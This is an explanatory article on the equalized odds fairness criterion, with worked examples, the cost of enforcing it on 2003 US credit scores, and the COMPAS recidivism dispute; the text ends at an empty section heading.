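# Equalized odds and the case for caution before enforcing it

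## What equalized odds requires

Equalized odds is a fairness test for classifiers, the models that sort people into categories such as "likely to repay a loan" and "unlikely to repay". A classifier passes when people with the same true outcome are equally likely to get a given prediction, whatever group they belong to. For example, among applicants who would repay, women and men must have the same chance of approval, and the same must hold among applicants who would default.

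The name comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, but the idea is older. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, trace similar criteria to research on educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s. A 1978 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration discussed equal true and false positive rates as a standard for a fair test. Other authors call the same requirement separation, error rate balance or avoiding disparate mistreatment.

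### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers first compute a score for each person that rises with the estimated chance of some outcome. Whoever runs the system then picks a threshold, and the classifier flags everyone who scores above it. A flag is called a "positive" whether it is good news (a loan) or bad news (detention before trial). Barocas and colleagues warn that this often causes confusion, because a "positive" in lending may mean repayment in one analysis and default in another.

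Once the true outcomes are known, every person falls into one of four cells. People with the outcome are true positives if the classifier flagged them and false negatives if it missed them. People without the outcome are false positives if the classifier flagged them and true negatives if it left them alone. The two-by-two table of these counts is the confusion matrix, and the error rates all come from it:

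- The true positive rate is the share of people who have the outcome whom the classifier flags. Doctors call it sensitivity, and machine learning researchers often call it recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier flags. Specificity is one minus this.
- The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. It describes the group and does not depend on the classifier at all.

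Lowering the threshold flags more people who have the outcome and more who don't, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate rise together. Plotting one against the other as the threshold moves gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the classifier flags nobody to the corner where it flags everybody. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal between the two, and a more informative score gives a curve that bows further above it. Each group has its own curve. If the score is less informative for one group, that group's curve lies lower, and changing the threshold only moves the group along that curve.

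Calibration is a different property from equalized odds. A score is calibrated if 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent risk turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. Calibration by group requires this within each group. It generally conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ between groups, and the dispute over recidivism scores was about this conflict.

### The definition

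Write $Y$ for the true outcome, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $A$ for the group. In the definition of Hardt and colleagues, a classifier satisfies equalized odds if $\hat{Y}$ and $A$ are independent conditional on $Y$. In plain words, for someone who already knows a person's true outcome, learning the person's group gives no further information about the prediction. With two possible outcomes and two groups $a$ and $b$, this comes down to two equations:

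$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=b)$$

The first equation requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, and the second requires the same false positive rate. Both groups must therefore be at the same point on the ROC plot.

Equal opportunity keeps the first equation and drops the second. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where $Y=1$ is the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay must then have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, but for people who would default, that chance may differ between groups.

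Demographic parity, the older alternative, requires only that the classifier flag the same share of each group. Because it ignores the true outcome, it can be used where nobody has reliable records of who had that outcome. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relies on an equivalent measure in its framework for assessing discrimination by profiling. Equalized odds can't be used without reliable outcome records, because it compares error rates, which are calculated from those records.

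### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people have the outcome, and in group B, 200 do, so the base rates are 50 and 20 percent. A classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups.

| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Does not have it | 50 | 450 | 500 |
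| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The true positive rates are 400/500 and 160/200, both 0.8. The false positive rates are 50/500 and 80/800, both 0.1. The classifier satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity too.

It also flags 450 people in group A and only 240 in group B, so it fails demographic parity by a wide margin. Bargh and colleagues give the general formula. With base rate $p$, the share of a group that the classifier flags is

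$$p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For group A this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and for group B it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one share from the other leaves the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and in the second case the classifier flags people with the outcome no more often than people without it. Bargh and colleagues construct such a case, a hypothetical bank that preselects 30 percent of good payers and 30 percent of bad payers in each of two groups. It passes both tests and might as well have drawn lots.

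A classifier can also have equal error rates across groups and still be more accurate for one group than another. In the shorter conference version of the 2016 paper, Hardt and colleagues wrote that the criterion enforces "equal accuracy in all demographics", which can lead readers to confuse the two. In the example, the classifier is right about 850 people in group A and 880 in group B, because it does better on people without the outcome and group B has more of them. Equal accuracy can also hide unequal errors. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) imagine two men and two women, with one of each able to repay a loan. A model that approves both men and rejects both women is right half the time for each sex, but its true positive rate is 1 for men and 0 for women.

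### Why Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it

Two simpler remedies for discrimination already existed in 2016, but Hardt and colleagues thought both were inadequate. One was to delete race or sex from the data, which rarely achieves much because many weakly related features can together stand in for the deleted one. For example, a single website visit is almost useless for predicting a person's sex, but a full browsing history can predict it well.

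The other remedy was demographic parity, and they repeated two objections to it from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. In the worked example, a perfect classifier would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. A classifier that flagged 350 in each would miss at least 150 people in group A who have the outcome and flag at least 150 in group B who do not.

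A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, since its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. Hardt and colleagues concluded that the criterion fits the usual aim of building accurate models. But making an imperfect classifier more accurate can also widen the gap in error rates between groups, if the improvement benefits only the better-served group.

Their second reason concerns models that work well only for the majority. Suppose a model is right about 95 percent of people in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and about 60 percent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 91.5 percent, which looks respectable, and its owner has little commercial reason to improve it for the remaining tenth. Under equalized odds, the performance of the whole system depends on the group it serves worst, so the owner has a reason to serve that group better.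 Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, who can collect better data, as the people the model misjudges cannot. Barocas and colleagues defend the criterion on similar grounds. They argue that it draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes, and that there is reason to fear that error rates are higher for groups that are already disadvantaged.

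### What a pass or a failure proves

Hardt and colleagues recommended their criterion as a way of finding problems that need a closer look. They wrote that satisfying it is not conclusive proof of fairness and that violating it is not proof of unfairness.

Satisfying equalized odds proves little about a classifier, partly because the criterion requires equal error rates across groups without limiting how high they are. A classifier that flags everybody satisfies it, and so does one that flags nobody. The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. If their errors differ by group, a problem known as label bias, error rates that are equal when measured against the records may be unequal in reality.

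The claim that a failure proves little needs more argument, which the 2016 paper provides with two imaginary worlds. Each world has two equally large groups, coded +1 and −1. About 88 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second would repay a loan.

In the first world, an applicant's financial record predicts repayment and is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score combines the financial record with the group code, so it marks people up or down for their group. Hardt and colleagues say this seems like profiling. In the second world, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups. The most accurate score in that world is wealth, without the group code.

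Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and groups have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. If applicants are approved when they are more likely to repay than default, the most accurate score approves about 98 percent of the people who would repay in one group and 50 percent in the other. It also approves about 50 percent and 2 percent, respectively, of those who would default. The score violates equalized odds by the same large amount whether it penalizes people for their group or depends only on their wealth. A test that uses only scores, outcomes and groups therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds, and doing so requires finding out what the features mean and how they came about.

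### Measuring the gap

In practice no classifier has exactly equal rates, so auditors measure how far apart the rates are. Fairlearn, a software library for assessing fairness, subtracts the lowest true positive rate in any group from the highest, does the same for the false positive rate, and reports the larger difference. Zero means all groups have the same rates. The rule works for any number of groups, including groups formed by combining attributes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), for example, uses highest-minus-lowest differences to extend its measures of disparity to Black men, white men, Black women and white women. Combinations matter because a classifier can have equal rates by race and by sex and still do much worse for Black women.

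With more than two outcomes, such as three tiers of credit, there is a rate for every pairing of a true class with a predicted class. Grazioso and colleagues compare these rates for every pair of groups and report the largest difference, which lies between 0 and 1. The user then decides how large a gap to tolerate. They compared this method with a common shortcut, in which the auditor merges all classes but one and treats the problem as binary. On a three-class version of the Adult income dataset, the full method gave an equalized odds gap between the sexes of 0.33. For the same predictions, the shortcut gave 0.09 when the class kept separate was low income and low education. It gave 0.33 when that class was low income and high education, where the disparity was greatest, but an auditor would not know in advance which class that was. Grazioso and colleagues note that neither the General Data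 Protection Regulation nor the AI Act specifies how to measure bias, so European law does not settle which method to use.

Hardt and colleagues assumed that the rates were known, without sampling error, but this assumption fails when people are finely divided into small groups. Suppose the worked example had a third group in which only 20 people have the outcome, and the classifier flags 14 of them. The true positive rate is 0.7 against 0.8 elsewhere, a gap of 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 30 points worse to 10 points better. With 2,000 such people and the same rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 14 points worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling variation cannot explain, which is the distance from zero to the near end of the interval. The small group would then score 0 and the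 large one about 6 points. A score of 0 means that the data cannot establish a disparity, though one may still exist.

### Enforcing equality

Enforcing equalized odds means changing the classifier until the gap between groups closes, whereas measuring the gap leaves its predictions unchanged. Developers can change the classifier during training or by post-processing, which alters a finished model's decisions without retraining it, for example by using a different cut-off score for each group (group-specific thresholds).

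Suppose the classifier in the worked example found only 60 percent of the people with the outcome in group B, and still 80 percent in group A, with equal false positive rates. The true positive rates would then differ by 0.2, with group B worse off. Finding 40 more of these people in group B would close the gap, but so would missing 100 more in group A. Philosophers call the second option leveling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Minimax fairness, an alternative aim, avoids this by choosing the model whose worst-served group does as well as possible, whether or not gaps remain.

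Enforcement also acts on any disparity the data show, even one that is only noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses the term "fairness overfitting" for training that gives up accuracy to remove such noise.

The argument from incentives partly holds even without enforcement. Barocas and colleagues point out that measuring and reporting error rates by group can by itself push decision makers toward better data and models, and they caution against treating fairness criteria as "constraints that we can optimize for without further thought". Hardt and colleagues, who devised a post-processing method for enforcing equalized odds, wrote that investing in better features and more data is always an alternative, and that their method should be used only when that is no longer an option.

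## Credit scores: the first method for enforcing it, and its price

Along with their definition, Hardt and colleagues proposed a post-processing method for enforcing it. The method calculates new cut-off scores from a sample of people whose scores, groups and outcomes are known. After that, the decision maker needs only a person's score and group to apply the cut-offs.

The method was tested on American credit scores, so a "positive" here means a loan. Repayers are applicants who would pay a loan back, and defaulters are applicants who would not. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get one.

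### How the method works

The method starts from each group's ROC curve, which shows every pair of rates the group can have with a single threshold. Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point on the plot, so with one threshold per group the lender can use only the points where all the curves meet. They might meet only at the two corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

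The lender has more options if it can approve some applicants at random. It can set two thresholds for a group, approve everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one, and approve people in between with a fixed probability. As that probability goes from 0 to 1, the group's true and false positive rates move along the straight line between two points on its curve. Such lines cover the area between the curve and the diagonal of random guessing, so the lender can reach any point there.

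The next step is to find the area that lies under every group's curve, because all groups can reach the points in it. Its upper edge follows whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate. Within this area the lender looks for the cheapest point. If $p$ is the share of all applicants who are repayers, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a loan to a defaulter and $c_{FN}$ the cost of turning away a repayer, the average cost per applicant is

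$$c_{FP}\,(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR} + c_{FN}\,p\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})$$

The cheapest point for the lender is always on the upper edge, because at any point below the edge, the lender could approve more repayers without approving more defaulters.

Finally, the lender sets the thresholds that bring each group to the chosen point. A group whose curve passes through the point needs one ordinary threshold. For the other groups, the lender must decide some applications at random. Suppose the point is on group B's curve, with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.2. The score is more informative for group A, so its curve is higher. With a single threshold and the same false positive rate, the lender could approve 80 percent of group A's repayers, but equalized odds allows only 60 percent.

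To match group B's rates, the lender combines a strict threshold with a lax one. At the strict threshold, it would approve 50 percent of group A's repayers and 5 percent of its defaulters. At the lax one, it would approve all of the group's repayers and 80 percent of its defaulters. If applicants between the two thresholds have a 20 percent chance of a loan, the lender approves 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60 percent of group A's repayers and 5 + 0.2 × 75 = 20 percent of its defaulters. Compared with the single threshold, 200 of every 1,000 repayers in group A lose a loan and nobody in group B gains one, which is leveling down. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that an equalized odds classifier "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

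Equal opportunity is easier to achieve than equalized odds because it requires only that groups have the same true positive rate. Each group can stay on its own ROC curve with a single threshold, so no loan decision has to be randomized.

### The price on the 2003 scores

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003, which the credit bureau TransUnion produced and the US Federal Reserve published in aggregate. The scores run from 300 to 850. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers compared four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and Black.

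Hardt and colleagues studied a hypothetical lender. A common cut-off for prime loans was a score of 620, which corresponded to a non-default rate of 82 percent, so they assumed that a loan pays off only if the applicant's chance of not defaulting is at least 82 percent. This makes lending to someone who defaults 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as turning away someone who would repay. They calculated how much profit the lender would keep under five policies.

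| Policy | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Single threshold | The same cut-off score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same true positive rate in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same true and false positive rates in every group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The same share of each group approved | 69.8% |

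Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2 percent of its profit and equalized odds costs 19.8 percent, so most of the loss under equalized odds comes from also equalizing the false positive rate. The scores predict default best for white people, and equalized odds prevents the lender from using that extra accuracy to avoid white defaulters, which equal opportunity still allows.

The effects on borrowers are more mixed than the example with groups A and B suggests. Under a single threshold, Black repayers have the lowest true positive rate of the three groups, meaning they are much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian repayers. Equalized odds helps them by moving the average threshold for Black applicants from the profit-maximizing level toward the lower one that demographic parity would set. White and Asian repayers bear part of the burden, because a common true positive rate has to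 be lower than the highest rate any group had before.

Equal opportunity helps Black repayers too, though, and by slightly more than equalized odds does. Hardt and colleagues report that equalized odds makes lending more conservative, so loans become slightly harder to get for repayers in all groups. Equalized odds also requires equal treatment of defaulters. Under equal opportunity, white defaulters have a harder time getting loans than defaulters from minorities, which is unfair by the standard of equalized odds. Someone who cares mainly about creditworthy people being turned away has little reason to prefer equalized odds, at least on these data.

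The 19.8 percent figure is an illustration, not an estimate for real lending. At a score of 620, about 18 percent of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on a new loan was about 2 percent. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly.

### Whether another method would be cheaper

Post-processing can only use the score it is given, so part of the added loss might come from the method and not from the criterion. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of repaying, given the available data, then post-processing it achieves the lowest expected loss of any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, so the method adds none. For a score that is close to the best one, they also proved an upper limit on the loss the method adds,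 and this limit shrinks as the score improves.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) showed how badly post-processing can do when this condition fails. In its example, half of all people have the outcome. Group membership matches the outcome for, say, 90 percent of people, and one other feature matches it for 80 percent. A classifier trained to give the most accurate yes-or-no answer uses group membership alone and is wrong 10 percent of the time.

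Post-processing then uses only the classifier's output and the group, which are identical. It can equalize the error rates only by ignoring both, so the corrected classifier is wrong half the time. A classifier that used only the other feature would also satisfy equalized odds, but would be wrong 20 percent of the time.

The classifier lost the information about the other feature when it reduced its output to yes or no. A probability score would have kept that information, and post-processing could then have recovered the better classifier. Woodworth and colleagues gave a second example in which even a score fails, because the developer allows only very simple models and the best of these again uses only group membership. They proposed training the model with an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then post-processing it with the other half.

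Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether such cases come up in practice. They trained about 11,000 models on six survey datasets, most from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, to predict outcomes such as income or employment. Some were ordinary models, and others were built with one of five fairness methods that change the training data or the training process.

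Earlier comparisons often used methods that started from models of different quality, and they held post-processing to exact equality while the competing methods left a small gap. Cruz and Hardt fixed the first problem by "unprocessing" every model, which means choosing new group-specific thresholds for accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the underlying score is. They fixed the second by extending the 2016 method to aim for any chosen gap.

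They then post-processed the most accurate model for each dataset to a range of gaps. On every dataset and at every gap size, the result matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. Some training-time methods had an advantage because they produced better scores. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate score came from a model trained with a fairness method, and post-processing that model also gave the best results. One of the stronger training-time methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it started from.

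Allowing a small gap can also remove the need for random decisions. In one of the paper's examples, exact equality required them, but a tolerated gap of 5 percentage points let every group have an ordinary threshold. This matters because applicants might reasonably object to being denied a loan at random.

Hardt co-invented the method that performed best, but the code and detailed results are public. The finding also fits the theory, since standard models probably get close to the best possible score on this kind of data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. For tables of financial records, their results suggest that a lender who must equalize error rates gains little from a more elaborate fairness method and would do better to look for a more accurate score.

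### Whether lenders would collect better data

Hardt and colleagues used the same point to defend the high price. A lender bound by equalized odds can recover some of the lost profit by finding data that predict repayment better for the worst-served group. This is true even if the group is very small, because the lowest curve limits the lender's results for everyone. Equal opportunity creates a similar but weaker incentive.

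The argument assumes that a lender who earns less because of poor predictions will spend more on improving them. In *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues built an economic model in which the opposite happens. In the model, a firm decides how much to spend on the accuracy of its algorithm, which separates good applicants from bad ones less well in the protected group. They compared equal opportunity with equal treatment, which is the usual practice under US law and bars a firm from using group membership in its decisions.

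In their model, the firm spends less on accuracy under equal opportunity. The rule makes it turn away fairly safe applicants from the better-predicted group, accept riskier ones from the other group, or both, so it earns less from each improvement in accuracy. The less accurate algorithm makes lending riskier, so the firm raises its thresholds for everyone. If the market is risky enough, the threshold for the protected group ends up higher than under equal treatment. Both groups then get fewer loans, and the firm makes less profit.

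Fu and colleagues also considered the objection that approving more people from the protected group would produce more data about them. In their extended model, predictions for that group improve more slowly under equal opportunity because the firm approves fewer people overall.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't quite address the original argument. Fu and colleagues modeled equal opportunity, for which Hardt and colleagues claimed only the weaker incentive. The firm in the model also chooses only how much to spend on its algorithm overall, whereas the original argument is mainly about where the money goes. A lender might spend less in total and still spend more on the group it predicts worst. Neither team observed real lenders, so the incentive remains a hypothesis.

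Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used credit scores are noisier for groups that US lenders have historically under-served. The scores are about 10 percent less predictive for people in the bottom fifth by income than for people with higher incomes, according to an account of the research by Stanford's business school.

Blattner and Nelson checked whether the algorithms were at fault by testing models tuned specifically to minority and low-income borrowers. These models were hardly any better, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The problem was thin credit files. When someone has had few loans or credit cards, there is little data to predict from, and one or two blemishes make such a record especially hard to interpret. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the disparities in approval rates by about half.

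Hardt and colleagues were right that better data would help, probably a lot, but it is less clear that the lender can supply it. A lender can't collect the borrowing history of someone who has never borrowed. It could use other records, or make some loans partly to learn from them, but much of the data in a credit file comes from other lenders. The incentive to improve the data should work better where the decision maker controls its own data collection.

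### The same correction in two different worlds

A gap in error rates can also have different causes that call for different responses. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary worlds in which the most accurate score has identical statistics, but in one it marks people down for their group and in the other it measures their wealth. In both worlds, the equalized odds correction subtracts the group code (+1 or −1) from the score and then applies one cut-off to everybody, but its effect on applicants differs between the two.

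In the first world, subtracting the code leaves only the applicant's financial record, so everyone with the same record gets the same decision. The correction removes what looked like profiling.

In the second world, the lender starts from wealth, and subtracting the code means demanding more wealth from the richer group than from the poorer one. If both kinds of error count equally, the paper's formulas imply that an applicant in the richer group needs enough wealth to have an 88 percent chance of repaying, while one in the poorer group needs only enough for a 12 percent chance. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination" and compare it to affirmative action.

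The error rates are the same in both worlds. After the correction, the lender approves about 84 percent of repayers and 16 percent of defaulters in each group, and its overall accuracy falls from about 92 to 84 percent. An auditor who saw only these figures couldn't tell whether the lender had stopped or started penalizing people for their group.

Having all the features wouldn't settle it either, because they can have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Real credit scores could fit either reading. Hardt and colleagues note that the scores depend on things like how many bank accounts a person keeps, which may vary with culture and therefore with race. But people with less money may also really be more likely to fall behind on payments.

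### What the loans do to borrowers

An applicant with a 12 percent chance of repaying may not be better off with the loan. Hardt and colleagues counted a loan as a benefit to whoever received it, but a default damages the borrower's credit and makes the next loan harder to get. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, took this into account, using the 2003 scores of Black and white borrowers. (Hardt was again a coauthor.)

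In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. For someone whose chance of repaying is $q$, the expected change is

$$75q - 150(1-q) = 225q - 150$$

This is positive only if $q$ is above two thirds. The bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even, 80 percent if it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Between 67 and 80 percent, a loan helps the average borrower but loses the bank money, so a rule that pushes the bank to lend a little more does some good. Below 67 percent, the loan is bad for both.

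The result depends on how much a rule increases lending. With these numbers, demographic parity made the bank lend so much to Black applicants that their average score fell. Equal opportunity did not lower their average score, and changed it by about as much as unconstrained lending did. When Liu and colleagues assumed that a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the rules lowered the average score.

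Liu and colleagues proved that equal opportunity can, in theory, harm the disadvantaged group in two ways. It can lead a bank to lend too much to that group, most likely when the group is small, because lending more to a small group is a cheaper way to close the gap than lending less to a large one. It can also lead a bank to lend too little. A bank sometimes approves a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group, but a larger share of its repayers. Equalizing the true positive rates then means approving fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

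A rule that raises lending to a group is more likely to help if the bank underestimates that group's scores, because the bank then lends the group too little without the rule.

Liu and colleagues did not test equalized odds, but one of their proofs is relevant to it. When a lender approves a given share of a group, a single cut-off produces both the highest profit and the best average change in scores. A lottery does worse because some people with lower scores get loans while others with higher scores go without. Exact equalized odds generally requires a lottery in the groups whose curves lie above the chosen point. At the same rate of lending, those groups would have lower average scores afterward than they would with a single cut-off.

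A bank could also aim directly to improve borrowers' later scores. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. Their proposal depends on a good model of how loans affect people, which lenders may not have. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies the same idea during training by constraining the later effects of a classifier's predictions. This method needs no such model, but it needs records of how an earlier classifier's predictions later affected each person.

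The later effects can also work in the lender's favor. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) used the same credit data to examine whether a fairer policy could pay for itself once borrowers' scores had changed. It compared minimax fairness, which here means reducing the rejection rate of the group with the highest rate (Black applicants), with the aim of closing the gap in rejection rates between Black and white applicants.

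Minimax fairness lowered the threshold for Black applicants and left the one for white applicants almost unchanged. Up to a point, this reduced the lender's later losses, because newly approved borrowers who repaid became safer customers. The lender could lower the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and still reduce those losses if a repayment raised a borrower's score by 75 points, or to about 550 if it raised the score by 150.

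To close the gap, by contrast, the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants, from around 600 to 700 in one run, and so turned away people who would have become better customers. White applicants were the large majority, and the losses on them outweighed the gains on Black applicants. In this case, the lender's later losses were lowest with no fairness aim. Valdrighi and colleagues did not test equalized odds, but a lender can also satisfy it by approving fewer people from the better-served group.

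These results assume that a borrower whose score rises really becomes as likely to repay as other borrowers with that score, and the simulation covers only one round of lending. Valdrighi and colleagues also found that error rates can be a poor guide to how borrowers are doing. In an extreme run, repayment never raised scores and default lowered them by 150 points. In that run, lending more to Black applicants made the lender's decisions more accurate in the next round, because many of the new borrowers had defaulted and the lender was now right to reject them.

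## Recidivism scores: equal error rates against scores that mean the same for everyone

In a criminal court, a "positive" is a defendant whom a risk score marks as likely to reoffend. This label usually works against the defendant, whereas in lending a positive gets a loan. A defendant wrongly marked as positive may wait for trial in jail despite posing no danger.

The best-known of these scores is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe developed. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors, such as age and criminal history, but not race. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

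### The dispute over COMPAS

The dispute began with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years. It counted them as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
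|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who were arrested again, COMPAS failed to flag 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants. When the reporters used a stricter cut-off, counting only scores of 8 or more as flags, the false positive rates still differed, at 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

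Northpointe based its defense on the last row of the table, which shows that flagged defendants in both groups had roughly the same chance of a new arrest. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different score distributions. Individual scores also meant about the same thing for both groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 61 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

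Both sides were counting the same 805 Black defendants, who were flagged as higher risk but had no new arrest. ProPublica divided them by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, which gives 45 percent. Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 Black defendants who were flagged, which gives 37 percent. The same measure gives 41 percent for white defendants. The two rates for Black defendants are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so in its answer to the company when it described the 45 percent as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom the software misclassified.

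The same answer quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said the system might be unbiased from a sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's. A judge wants to know how likely a person with a given score is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be flagged anyway.

ProPublica also failed to apply its two-year cut-off to people who reoffended, as Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. This mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, which affected the last row of the table, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

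### Why the two measures conflict

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows with one line of algebra that two groups with different base rates can't have both the same PPV and the same error rates unless the classifier makes no false positives.

Take a group with base rate $p$. Flagged people who have the outcome make up $p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$ of the group, and flagged people who don't make up $(1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$. Dividing the second by the first gives

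$$\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{p\,\mathrm{TPR}}$$

and solving for the false positive rate gives

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same true positive rate, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their odds of reoffending, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is a group's reoffending rate. This follows from the definitions of these rates, so it holds for any way of sorting people into two categories, including a judge's intuition.

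In the opening example, groups A and B had base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and the classifier had a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both. It satisfied equalized odds. But 400 of the 450 flagged people in group A had the outcome, a PPV of 88.9 percent, while in group B it was 160 of 240, or 66.7 percent. The identity gives the right false positive rate both times:

$$1 \times 0.125 \times 0.8 = 0.1 \qquad\qquad 0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.1$$

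Suppose a flag must also mean an 88.9 percent chance of reoffending in group B. If the true positive rate stays at 0.8, the false positive rate in group B has to fall to 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.025, a quarter of the rate in group A. Keeping the false positive rate at 0.1 instead would require a true positive rate of 3.2, which is impossible.

For COMPAS, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, the Black false positive rate would therefore have been 1.63 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.91. COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap, and the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it a little. So some inequality in the error rates was unavoidable once a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups, but it did not have to be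 exactly this large. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs.

Equalized odds would have removed the gap in error rates but made a flag mean different things for Black and white defendants. Suppose both groups had the overall COMPAS rates, a true positive rate of 63 percent and a false positive rate of 32 percent. A flagged Black defendant would then have had a 67 percent chance of a new arrest, and a flagged white defendant a 56 percent chance. A judge who knew this would have had a reason to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

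The effect of unequal error rates depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova analyzed a rule that gives every flagged defendant a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among defendants who don't reoffend, the average penalty is then longer for Black defendants than for white defendants by the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, ProPublica's figures would imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended get about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts. Other risk tools direct people to support, so being flagged can benefit them.

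### Scores instead of flags

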